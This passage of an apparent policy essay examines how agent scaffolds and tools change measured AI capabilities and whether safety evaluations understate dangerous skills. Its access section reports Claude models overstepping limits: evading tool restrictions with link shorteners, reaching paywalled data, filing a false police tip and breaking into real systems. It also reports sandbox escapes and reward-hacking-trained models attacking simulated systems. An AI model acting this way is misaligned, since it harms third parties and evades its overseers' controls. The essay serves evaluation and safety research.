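If better models need less help from scaffolds, simple tests should understate their abilities less over time, even if evaluators change nothing. This seems to be happening on bug repair. Hu and colleagues found in results from a public leaderboard that OpenHands beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 5.5 with its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet. In their own tests, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from about 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.7 with Qwen3.7-Max.

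With DeepSeek's models, by contrast, OpenCode barely helped the oldest, DeepSeek-R1, helped the middle generations more, and gave the newest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a lead of just 0.6 points. On ProgramBench and on GitTaskBench, a set of open-ended tasks that involve using existing repositories, weaker models got no consistent benefit from OpenCode, and gains appeared only with stronger ones. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain level of capability to use a complex scaffold, and that more capable models can manage without one.

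On this account, a scaffold's benefit on a given task rises and then falls as models improve, and it peaks later for harder tasks. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's cross-derivative, which here measures how the scaffold's benefit changes as the model improves, is positive until the model can do the task in a simple loop and negative after that. The small models in the Toolformer experiment were in the rising phase, since most of the tools helped only models above a certain size.

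Before running the experiment, Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. Among the three Claude models, this prediction held on the easier questions, where the gap between scaffolds shrank from 25 points for the weakest model to 3 for the strongest. It failed on the harder questions, where the strongest Claude model had the largest gap of all. GPT-5.5 had small gaps at both levels, but it got about three quarters or more of the harder questions right in every scaffold, so those questions may have been easier for it.

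Pham and colleagues conclude that weaker models tend to gain more from scaffolds, but a model that starts at 60% has less room to improve than one that starts at 10%. Mini-SWE-agent removed about a fifth of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures, a sixth of Gemini 3.8 Flash's, over a third of GLM-5.3's, and almost none of Kimi K2.6's. Measured as the share of failures removed, the gains don't consistently rise or fall with the model's strength.

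Larger surveys show no simple trend either. *Harness-Bench* (2026) covers ten models, seven scaffolds and 274 tasks. On a lenient measure of success, stronger models' results varied much less between scaffolds (a correlation of −0.73). On a stricter measure the correlation was +0.16, which is not evidence of a trend with only ten models. *It's Not the Capability* (2026), a smaller study of 432 runs, also found no steady decline in the effect of scaffolds as models get stronger.

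The gain from better scaffolds therefore probably shrinks on tasks that models have mastered but persists on tasks they are only starting to manage. The choice of scaffold still matters most when an evaluator is testing whether a model has just become capable of something.

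## Whether added software also raises the ability to do harm

Almost all the gains so far were in ordinary work, such as fixing bugs, comparing memos and copying programs. The argument's second premise is that the software that produced those gains also raises the ability to do harm.

Added software can make a system more skilled at a harmful task, give it access to places where its actions affect real people, or change the model's behaviour, for instance by making it refuse fewer harmful requests. The chance that a harmful request ends in harm is roughly the chance that the model complies, times the chance that it then succeeds, times the chance that the success reaches a real target. Suppose a model complies with 20% of such requests and succeeds at half of those. In a sealed test environment, no success reaches a real target, so the chance of harm is zero. If the same model is connected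 to a real target and every success reaches it, the chance is 10%. Added software that doubled the model's success rate but halved its willingness to comply would leave that 10% unchanged, although a test of skill alone would show a large increase.

### Skill at harmful tasks

The idea that added software also raises the ability to do harm is most plausible in cybersecurity, because attacking software takes many of the same steps as repairing it. A programmer fixing a bug reads the code, reproduces the fault, makes a change and runs the program again. An attacker writing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software, also has to read code, run programs and revise what failed. A bare model can propose these steps but can't run anything. The loop and command line that helped GPT-4 Turbo fix bugs would presumably have helped it write exploits too.

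The case that added software also raises the ability to do harm is an argument from similarity, and recent cybersecurity scores do not test it directly. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra, without the safeguards used in its products, on two benchmarks that ask a model to turn known flaws into working exploits. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, against 78.5% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and succeeded 42.4% of the time on ExploitGym. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. The 21.5-point rise on ExploitBench compares two models, so it doesn't show how much lower either would score without its tools.

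A tester could isolate the software's effect by running Astra on the same flaws as a bare model, in a minimal loop, and in a scaffold built for attacks. ExploitGym would suit this better than ExploitBench, where a perfect score leaves no room for a better scaffold to help. METR's experiment with GPT-4 compared scaffolds in a similar way, but very little of it concerned cybersecurity.

Much biology testing measures knowledge, which a bare model can show by answering questions. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, a version close to the released one scored higher than any model the group had tested before on three of its four knowledge benchmarks. It also did very well on agentic tasks, such as reproducing published AI tools for biology and completing protein-design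 workflows.

A bare model could not complete those agentic tasks, since they involve running programs. Search tools might also raise scores on the knowledge benchmarks, since a large set of tools helped so much with Fischer and colleagues' questions about scientific papers. But a strong model may already know most of the answers on a virology test. Neither kind of score measures harm, because a person who learns something from a model still has to do the laboratory work.

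### A benign case from protein design

OpenAI's work on proteins shows in more detail how a general model and specialised software can divide a scientific task. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, reports that OpenAI's models can design protein structures and sequences by reasoning and writing code. The aim of the first laboratory experiment was to design small proteins that attach to a chosen target, a common first step towards a drug.

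GPT-6.2 used the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins to propose shapes for small proteins that might bind to them. For one target, it first worked out how the small protein and the target might interact, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and building blocks that would support the interaction. Specialised biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences (the order of the building blocks in each protein) and chose which candidates to test. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (凤凰网, 2026), 35 of the 322 tested designs (10.9%) bound to their target, including at least one for each of the five targets.

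The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised program for designing proteins, reported a success rate of 19%. That comparison is loose because a success rate depends on which targets researchers choose and how they pick candidates. On MotifBench, a computer benchmark, GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. A newer internal OpenAI model scored 43.7%, against RFdiffusion's 27.8%, though nobody had yet confirmed those designs in a laboratory.

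In a second experiment, the model redesigned proteins that already worked. It rewrote the target-binding parts of six small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) still bound. It also redesigned fragments of five therapeutic antibodies, and 66% of those new versions could still bind. Redesigning a known protein was evidently much easier than inventing one, so the 70% figure alone would give too favourable an impression of the system.

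In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's terms, a better general-purpose technology, GPT-6.2, replaced one piece of downstream technology here and still depended on another. It needed only general programming tools to propose shapes, a job that researchers would otherwise have given to a program like RFdiffusion, but it relied on specialised models for the sequences and for choosing candidates. The 10.9% can't be credited to the model or the tools alone, because it came from the whole combination, including the protein company Onava, which worked with OpenAI on the laboratory tests.

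The same division of labour could in principle help someone with bad intentions, so the case is relevant to the second premise. But binding to a target is far from causing disease, and this work did not measure that step.

### Access to real systems

Some harm takes no unusual skill. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action that Claude took in tests and in the company's own work. It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get past limits in its tool for reading web pages.

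Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies, and Anthropic briefed the White House. The company says the cases it knows of had minimal real-world impact. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, October 2026). The tip was marked as spam, but two months passed before anyone detected and reported it.

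Filling in a web form is a routine office skill, and a capability test would record it as one. A closed test would send the form to a mock website, which would show whether the model could complete it, but no police department would receive a false tip. The live connection therefore created a risk that the closed test could not show, even though the model's abilities had not changed. This risk also required no malicious user, unlike cases in which someone uses a model to attack others.

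In the link-shortening cases, Claude used an ordinary online service to get past the limits on its web-reading tool. A system can have wider access in practice than its developers intended, so a list of its tools and permissions may not reliably show what it can reach.

More serious incidents happened in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left them connected, so the models didn't need to break out of the test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that in one case the fictional target had the same name as a real website.

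In these four incidents, the testers provided the tools they had meant to provide, and only a network setting was wrong. This complicates the premise that *software* raises the ability to do harm, because an open network connection or a stored password is a decision about permissions, not complementary software like a browsing tool. Software and permissions usually arrive together, since a company has to connect an agent to something before it is useful. But an evaluator could give a model all the software its users will have and still miss the risk that comes from the connection.

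The AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a test and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

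Such actions seem to be far rarer in most other settings. When Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, it found three of the four incidents. A much wider search of 481 million records found no others of similar severity. These numbers can't be compared directly with AISI's 9 in 43, because AISI counted any unsanctioned action that affected someone, while Anthropic was looking for cases as serious as its break-ins, and many of the models in Anthropic's records may never have gone online. Still, the searches suggest that access by itself rarely leads to serious harm, and that the task, the instructions and the particular model matter a great deal.

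The models in both sets of cybersecurity tests also ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's general releases, because the testers wanted to see the models' full ability. The incidents are therefore better evidence about what access can add to a capable model than about how often a customer's agent would do the same.

A closed test can measure part of this. To study the causes of such incidents, Anthropic deliberately trained a model in 80 flawed environments that rewarded cheating, then put it in simulated scenarios based partly on real incidents. Another language model generated the response to every command, so no real systems were at risk. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack simulated outside systems. Several publicly available Claude models misbehaved less. Such a simulation can reveal a model's willingness to cause damage, but it can't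 show which real systems are poorly protected. Its results may also mislead if a model acts differently when it thinks the setting is fake. Anthropic suspects that the models in the real incidents interpreted evidence of a live connection in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation.

A model's skill can also give it access. According to Anthropic, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used an unknown vulnerability to escape from a sealed environment during an evaluation. A weak model in a sealed environment has no chance of reaching a real target, but a strong model's chance depends partly on how good it is at breaking out. The factors in the simple multiplication above are therefore not independent.

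After these incidents, Anthropic asked outside testers to run cybersecurity evaluations offline by default. This is a sensible way to protect people whose systems a model could reach, but it also means that more tests will leave out the internet access that allowed models to do damage with their skills.

### Behaviour inside a scaffold

A model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that can't do it. While testing another pre-release model, SecureBio found that two earlier models, Opus 4 and GPT 5.4, refused 35% to 90% of the questions on two of its biology tests. On the questions they answered, both scored higher than the new model, though those questions may have been easier if the models refused the more specialised ones. A scaffold that made such a model more willing to answer could raise its score sharply without adding to its knowledge.

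Gringras ran the largest controlled test of whether scaffolds change behaviour. The experiment collected 62,808 responses from six models and analysed 60,112 of them after removing faulty records. Each model answered the same questions in four configurations:

- Directly, as a bare model.
- In a ReAct loop with a calculator, a text search over the prompt and a scratchpad.
- With a second copy of the model criticising the first answer, which the first copy could then revise.
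- In a *map-reduce* scaffold, where the model splits the question into parts, separate runs answer the parts, and a final run combines the answers.

The questions came from tests of social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and refusal. Overall, 75.9% of the bare models' responses counted as safe, compared with 75.1% in the ReAct loop and 75.0% with the critic. Gringras had decided in advance to treat differences of less than 2 points as negligible, and both scaffolds met that standard. With map-reduce, 68.6% of responses were safe, a fall of 7.3 points, or one more unsafe response for every 14 questions.

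The averages hide large differences between models. The table gives the change from the bare model in percentage points.

| Model | ReAct loop | With critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

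On the sycophancy questions, the map-reduce scaffold made Opus 16.8 points worse and Llama 18.8 points better. A scaffold's effect on one model's behaviour is therefore a poor predictor of its effect on another's.

Much of the map-reduce effect may come from the test's format. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and when the model split a question into parts, it usually left out the answer options. The separate runs answered as if the question were open-ended, and the final run had to match their answers to the options. The largest fall was in truthfulness, from 83.5% to 64.2%. If the missing options caused this fall, it reflects lower accuracy and isn't evidence that the system became more willing to help a criminal.

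To check how much the question format matters, Gringras gave five models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Removing the options raised the share of safe answers from 33.7% to 53.3% on sycophancy, from 94.3% to 99.2% on bias and from 79.3% to 85.0% on truthfulness, but lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 9.2 points. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open-ended ones, so these gaps of roughly 5 to 20 points reflect how the answers were measured and not a change in the models. When the format stayed the same and each of three separate runs received the whole question, the scaffold made almost no difference. The models got 772 of 1,100 multiple-choice answers right both with it and without it.

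On these three tests, the usual multiple-choice format made models look less safe than open-ended questions would have. Because people mostly use deployed systems through open-ended text, this is the opposite of the error the argument predicts.

Only one of Gringras's four tests involves refusing harmful requests, and it can barely detect the change that would matter most for misuse, which is a model ceasing to refuse them. The test combines 375 safe prompts that a model should answer with 125 unsafe ones that it should refuse, so a system that refused nothing would score 75%. The bare models wrongly refused 30.9% of the safe prompts, so they could score only about 77% even if they refused every unsafe one. A scaffold that removed every refusal, right and wrong, might therefore lower the score by only about 2 points. Scores on this test improved with map-reduce, but the total doesn't show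 whether the models answered more safe requests or refused more dangerous ones.

The scaffolds were also limited. In the ReAct loop, the models used a tool in only about a quarter of their responses, and none of the tools could reach the internet or run commands. The loop left the models' behaviour almost unchanged, but this result may not hold for an agent that controls a computer.

Other studies suggest that it doesn't always hold. Gringras cites work by Andriushchenko and colleagues, who found leading models surprisingly willing to carry out openly malicious tasks when acting as agents. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) quotes Anthropic as finding that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 showed "elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse" in some computer-use settings. In a few instances, the models knowingly gave small amounts of support to chemical weapons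 efforts. "Elevated" could mean higher than in earlier models or higher than in the same models when they only chat. Only the second would be an effect of the added software.

Developers can also design scaffolds to make models behave better. Rosser and Foerster used an automatic search to find arrangements of several agents that improved safety by 79.4% on their measure. Whether a scaffold makes a model more or less likely to behave harmfully seems to depend mainly on what its designer put into it. Good average behavior across scaffolds offers little protection against someone who wants to misuse a model and can choose the scaffold.

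### Whether harmful tasks depend more on added software

Even if the premise holds, added software could improve performance on harmful tasks by more or less than it does on bug repair or office work. The gain could be larger because AI companies optimise their models for work that customers pay for, which may leave outsiders more room to improve performance on dangerous tasks, as METR suggested about GPT-4. Companies also train their models to refuse such tasks, so an outsider's prompts and scaffold might recover ability that a simple test did not reveal.

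However, attackers don't need much special software when general-purpose software works for them. Most of the tools in Stein's count are for software development, and a command line works the same way whether the user wants to repair a program or break into it. Companies that train models to be good at long coding tasks are therefore training many of the skills an attacker needs. In cybersecurity, this probably makes the extra gain from a purpose-built attack scaffold smaller than METR's reasoning suggests, at least for recent models. But this overlap also makes the second premise more plausible, because the software that raises commercial value is largely the same software that would raise the ability to attack.

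The overlap is smaller in biology and chemistry. An answer to a virology question may need no added software, a computational design needs some, and making a physical substance needs equipment and practical skill that no scaffold supplies. The protein work also suggests that specialised programs can become less necessary at one step but remain necessary at the next. A single figure for how much "tools" add to biological risk would mix these different needs together.

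Access is the benefit of added software that carries over least from legitimate to criminal use. A hospital can give its own scheduling agent the passwords to its records, and much of the agent's value comes from that access. An outside attacker with the same model and scaffold starts without the passwords, so the added software makes the attacker more skilled but doesn't provide the same access. The exception is the hospital's own agent, which already has the passwords and, like Claude on the police website, would only have to do something nobody intended to cause harm.

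## What evaluators test in practice

The argument's third premise is that evaluators test models with less software than deployment will have. In most of the tests that companies and governments rely on today, testers put models in agent loops, give them tools and often switch off their refusals. Biology is a partial exception, since many tests there still ask questions that a bare model can answer. Testers' written commitments vary a good deal, though, and outsiders can check few of them. Academic papers, by contrast, mostly test outdated models and seldom report whether the models had any tools.

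### How outside testers work

Britain's AI Security Institute treats elicitation as part of the test. Its Science of Evaluations team spent two months combining different groups' practices into one checklist for elicitation experiments. Testers set a baseline, choose a specific type of analysis and run a small pilot. They look for gross failures, check that the model uses its tools properly and work through the prompting techniques that might help. They also write up what didn't work, so colleagues don't repeat it. The checklist guards against data leakage, which occurs if someone tunes a scaffold on the tasks used for the final score.

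The institute also uses elicitation to represent different attackers, who vary in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and computing power. Someone with little skill may only be able to write prompts, while a well-funded group could run many copies of a model together, so one score can't describe both. The institute admits that elicitation is partly a craft and that current methods that work on one model or task often don't work on another.

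In late 2025, METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, as an agent with up to 32 million tokens per attempt, the largest budget METR had used until then. It measured a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes (95% interval: 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes). With the scaffold from OpenAI's Codex product, METR measured a horizon of less than an hour. The comparison is rough because the tasks were not exactly the same, but a tester who used only the Codex scaffold would probably have reported a time horizon less than half as long.

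METR could not know whether OpenAI had a better method, so it relied on the company's word. OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance "drastically". That assurance would still be true if OpenAI had not shared techniques that help a fair amount. OpenAI also stated that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities and knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results. METR did not verify these statements, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published account.

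A moderate error would not have mattered here. METR wanted to know whether such models could automate AI research or keep themselves running without human help, and it considered even a 20-hour horizon, more than seven times what it measured, too short for either. The same unverified assurance would matter much more for a model close to a threshold.

### What the companies have promised

Companies run many of the tests used to decide whether a model needs extra safeguards. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, after expert assessments and a few days of internal tests on Astra, the company concluded it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

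Not every company's safety policy covers elicitation. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists seven companies whose policies do, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and Nvidia also have safety policies but are not on the list.

OpenAI makes the clearest commitment about scaffolds. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to testing with the best scaffolds available at the time and the most capable settings, and OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach. Evaluators could not check some of the framework's thresholds on a bare model. A model can reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, using tools and without human help. It can reach that level in biology by making a biological threat from start to finish once someone has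 connected it to laboratory equipment. OpenAI's biology tests also cover how well a model uses relevant tools, for example to order materials online.

In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google aims to assess the systems that people will probably build with a model, not just the model it has today. But it only "seeks" to apply "appropriate" scaffolding, computing power and other aids.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no rule about scaffolds or tools in its sections on thresholds and risk reports. Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, for instance with capability tests, and to share what it finds, but readers can't tell from the policy how much effort that requires. Anthropic doesn't necessarily test bare models, though. In the cybersecurity tests that went wrong, Claude had tools and, by mistake, a live internet connection.

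Testers also need time to do this well, so testing more often can make the tests weaker. Anthropic (2026) reports in its version history that in 2024 it found some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning or taking the best of several answers. It thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. It also extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed and lower-quality elicitation.

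How hard a tester needs to try depends on the attacker. OpenAI aims to approximate everything that the attacker it has in mind could get out of the model, so it tests a version that almost never refuses. If it planned to release the weights, it would also test a retrained version, since attackers could then retrain the model themselves.

Google says its tests should be conservative because others may put significantly more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than it does when assessing risk. It makes an exception for AI research, because it doesn't expect other groups to put much more work into that than its own staff do. It can also look at how much its models have sped up its own research, which is closer to measuring a deployed system than any benchmark is.

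For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic describes the attackers as a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. But its policy does not require testers to match what such a team could get from a model.

Most retesting rules depend on what the company itself does. OpenAI reapplies its framework when it releases a model's weights, lets users retrain the model or adds significant features, but only if the change means the earlier findings no longer reasonably apply. It also reapplies the framework to a new agent product that substantially advances the frontier. For improvements made by outsiders, OpenAI has promised only to watch for new techniques and reassess "as needed".

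After a model's first release, Google requires another full assessment only for a new version that performs materially better and could undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Anthropic mainly follows a schedule, publishing a risk report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models and includes test results for each. The rules for these reports don't require it to rerun old tests with newer scaffolds.

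### Models and systems in EU law

The EU's AI Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A general-purpose AI model is a component that companies can build into many products. It becomes part of an AI system once someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The Act puts extra duties, including model evaluation, on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Adding a scaffold to a finished model can make it more capable without raising that count.

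Companies that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to meeting these duties, agree to test more than the model alone. They must use state-of-the-art elicitation and match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model. They must also test the model the way they expect customers to use it, for example with equivalent scaffolds and tools. They have to revisit their assessment if the model later gains tools that materially change its abilities, or if customers build it into systems in a materially different way.

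As written, the Code is more specific than Google's or Anthropic's policy about whom and what a test should match. The legal category is still defined by the model, however. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company handles models covered by the Act, depends on legal compute thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not depend on those thresholds, and it covers agentic systems as well as models.

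### Can testers keep up with attackers?

A promise to match the attacker is hard to keep. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) largely agree with Redwood Research that a test can rule out misuse only if the testers outdo the attackers. They think this is possible in principle, because testers can have things that attackers lack, such as a model without safety training or the means to retrain it. That advantage disappears if someone steals or publishes the weights. Testers can probably outdo amateurs but may not match a hostile state. In 2024 Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that evaluations were overlooking important threats or drawing out too little of models' capabilities.

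On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws known as buffer overflows. Other researchers, working on Project Naptime, then tried the same model in a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

The first result was therefore too low by a factor of 14, about twice the ratio between GPT-4 Turbo's best and worst scores on bug repair. This directly supports the second premise, because the scaffold improved a skill that attackers want. But the comparison covers only one class of flaw and an old model, so it is much better evidence of how wrong a test can be than of how wrong the tests behind current release decisions are.

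A score is only a lower bound on a system's abilities, so Barnett and Thiergart worry more about an AI system that acts against its developers, because it might use abilities that no human had managed to draw out. But they suggest, with great uncertainty, that future models may be easier to test because they will need less scaffolding. Later results on bug repair fit that guess, but results on harder tasks fit it less well.

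### What academic papers test

Gringras, who ran the experiment on scaffolds and safety behaviour, also audited the research literature with Misha Salahshoor. For *Frontier Lag*, they used a language model to screen 112,303 papers and identified 18,574 that tested named language models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law and education. They measured how outdated the tested models were using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150.

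In 12,668 of the papers, the best model tested scored a median of 10.45 points below the best one publicly available at the time. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 scores roughly 8 points higher on the index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In papers from early 2026, the most common main model was GPT-4o, followed by GPT-4.

The estimated gap depends heavily on when testing is assumed to have taken place. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could analyse gave the date of testing. For the rest, they assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a year lowers it to 3.83. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a score, the median was 3.52. Researchers who reported dates may have been more careful than most in other ways too, so the true median for the whole literature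 could well be higher than 3.52.

The gap reflects only the choice of model, not weak elicitation, because the index gives each model one score whatever tools or prompts a paper used. Some researchers tested old models and others tested cheaper versions of current ones, but the audit doesn't show how much of the gap each choice explains. The audit includes a separate comparison for 4,014 papers whose main model had a stronger sibling released within 90 days. The median difference between the main model and its sibling was 12.63 points, but almost two thirds of these papers used GPT-3.5 Turbo when GPT-4 was available. In the audit's data, those two models were released exactly 90 days apart. Moving GPT-4's release date by one day cuts the median to 8.54, though 3,965 papers still qualify.

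For elicitation, the audit checked only what papers disclosed, using the 4,766 with machine-readable full text. Of those that tested a model able to use tools, 5.6% reported whether it had used any. Of those that tested a reasoning model, 21.2% reported whether reasoning was switched on. Only 36 of 3,052 papers, about 1%, gave every setting that applied. Researchers who don't mention tools probably didn't provide any, so many of these papers presumably tested bare models, but nobody has counted how many.

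*Frontier Lag* includes an illustration in which nine successive downgrades reduce a SWE-bench score from 80.8% to 9.9%. Only three of the nine steps rest on direct comparisons on that benchmark, and each of the three also switches to an older model. The steps that remove the scaffold and the tools also change the model. The illustration therefore can't show how much weak elicitation alone lowers the score, because it doesn't separate the effect of software from the effect of using a worse model.

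Papers like these probably have little influence on release decisions, but they can mislead people who cite them, because about 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested. For example, a doctor or an official may read that "AI" fails at diagnosis when the paper showed only that GPT-4o failed at it without a search tool.

### Which scaffold to test

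A tester who decides not to test the bare model still has to choose a scaffold, and the right choice depends on how the result will be used.

Testing every model in the same scaffold, as Vals AI does for its ranking, shows which does best under those conditions and lets researchers track progress over time. But a common scaffold may suit some models better than others. Li and colleagues found that Claude and GPT-6 Astra swapped ranks between the OpenHands and Pi scaffolds. A common scaffold may also be a poor one for the task. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites a leaderboard on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 68% of a small set of bugs when run in SWE-agent and 34% when run in the leaderboard's own general-purpose scaffold.

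A hospital that wants to buy a scheduling agent should test the product it will use, with the same permissions and safeguards. It would learn little from that test about an attacker who builds a different system, and the result would go out of date when the product changed. The product's scaffold also isn't necessarily the strongest one, as METR found with Codex.

For decisions about dangerous capabilities, it makes sense to use the best of several scaffolds, because the tester wants to know what a determined person could get out of the model. Testing several takes more resources, and the best one may have scored highest partly by luck. In an extreme example, METR took the best result any agent had achieved on each task and calculated that an imaginary agent with all those results would have a time horizon of about 10 hours. METR doesn't believe anyone could build an agent close to that level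 if it had only one attempt at each task. Testers can avoid most of this bias by choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and scoring it on another.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30,859 runs on 22 benchmarks to see which rankings would hold up if the tasks or scaffolds changed. It measured reliability from 0 to 1, as the share of the variation relevant to a ranking that reflects lasting differences between the things ranked. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for complete systems (one model in one scaffold), but ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 for the underlying models, depending on the benchmark. The paper also estimated how closely rankings of the same models on the same tasks would agree under two different scaffolds. Agreement ranged from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another.

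Adding tasks does little to fix this. As the number of tasks grows, the reliability of a ranking of models approaches

σ²<sub>*M*</sub> / (σ²<sub>*M*</sub> + σ²<sub>*MA*</sub> / *n*)

Here σ²<sub>*M*</sub> is the variance between models, σ²<sub>*MA*</sub> is the variance that arises because some models suit some scaffolds better, and *n* is the number of scaffolds. If the two variances are equal, reliability cannot exceed 0.5 with one scaffold or 0.8 with four, however many tasks the tester adds. On the benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues studied, unlimited extra tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.1.

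Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks helped more, raising the projected reliability of an overall ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. The estimates for single benchmarks are rough because the nine from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard each had results from only two or three scaffolds.

These results concern the ranking of models, so they can't be used to measure how far tests understate ability. A scaffold that raised every model's score equally would leave the ranking unchanged, and Hardy and colleagues' formula for ranking models rightly leaves such an increase out. But a safety threshold is a fixed level, and the same increase could put several models above it. Tests with two different scaffolds could therefore produce the same ranking but lead to different conclusions about whether any of the models is dangerous.

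### Proposals for disclosure

If the scaffold affects the score this much, readers need to know which one the tester used. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* argues that comparisons of agents on long tasks are not valid without this information. Its proposed standard covers how the scaffold builds the prompt, handles tool calls and checks the model's output. Testers would either run every model in one specified scaffold, or run each model in several and report how much of the variation in scores comes from the model, from the scaffold and from how well the two work together.

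Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for research papers, which includes the exact model version, the date of testing, and the tools and scaffold. They want journals to enforce it and funders to make grants depend on disclosure. They also want funders to provide access to models, since some researchers may be testing old or cheap models because they can't afford better ones.

Full disclosure is harder to defend for tests of dangerous capabilities, because a detailed description of an effective hacking scaffold would also help hackers. Anthropic allows itself to remove material from its public risk reports if someone could use it to cause harm, but it must disclose that each cut exists. If a report covers models that could automate AI research and omits information a safety researcher would need to judge the risk, Anthropic requires at least one independent reviewer to receive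 a version cut only for legal reasons and publish an assessment of it. That reviewer could ask which scaffolds the company had tried and how well they worked, which METR had to take on trust.

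## Software built after the evaluation

Better testing at release removes only part of the shortfall described in the argument's third premise, because the rest comes from software that outside developers will write later.

This later software is the closest match to Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's theory, in which users respond to a better technology by improving their own technology. Better practice can correct a company's mistake of testing a model in a poor scaffold, but no test at release could include software that users build afterwards in response to the model.

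### Models that nobody can recall

A company that runs a model on its own servers can respond when someone builds a dangerous scaffold for it. Davidson and colleagues suggest monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, switching off risky features and limiting how often people can use the model. None of this works for an open-weight model, because the developer can't withdraw copies that people have downloaded.

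*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) tried to anticipate this for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, by training it as a malicious user might. It concluded that the release added little risk beyond that of existing open models, but acknowledged that the testers might not have reached the model's maximum ability. It also warned that a series of open releases could together reach a dangerous level even if each added only a little.

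*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes that developers repeat the relevant tests whenever a model's training, tools or agent abilities change materially. If a model is already public, developers can use a new test to warn defenders and guide the next release, but they can't change the copies people already have. They may also never hear about the change that should have prompted the test.

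The added risk from an old open model's hidden ability shrinks as better models appear, because an attacker would usually switch to a newer model instead of spending years on software for the old one. But the newer model has the same problem, since its developers also tested it before most of its software existed.

### Is there a large overhang?

A *capability overhang* is ability that a model already has but can use only with better software. If the overhang is large, safety thresholds may trigger too late, because a model that scored below a threshold could later cross it without further training.

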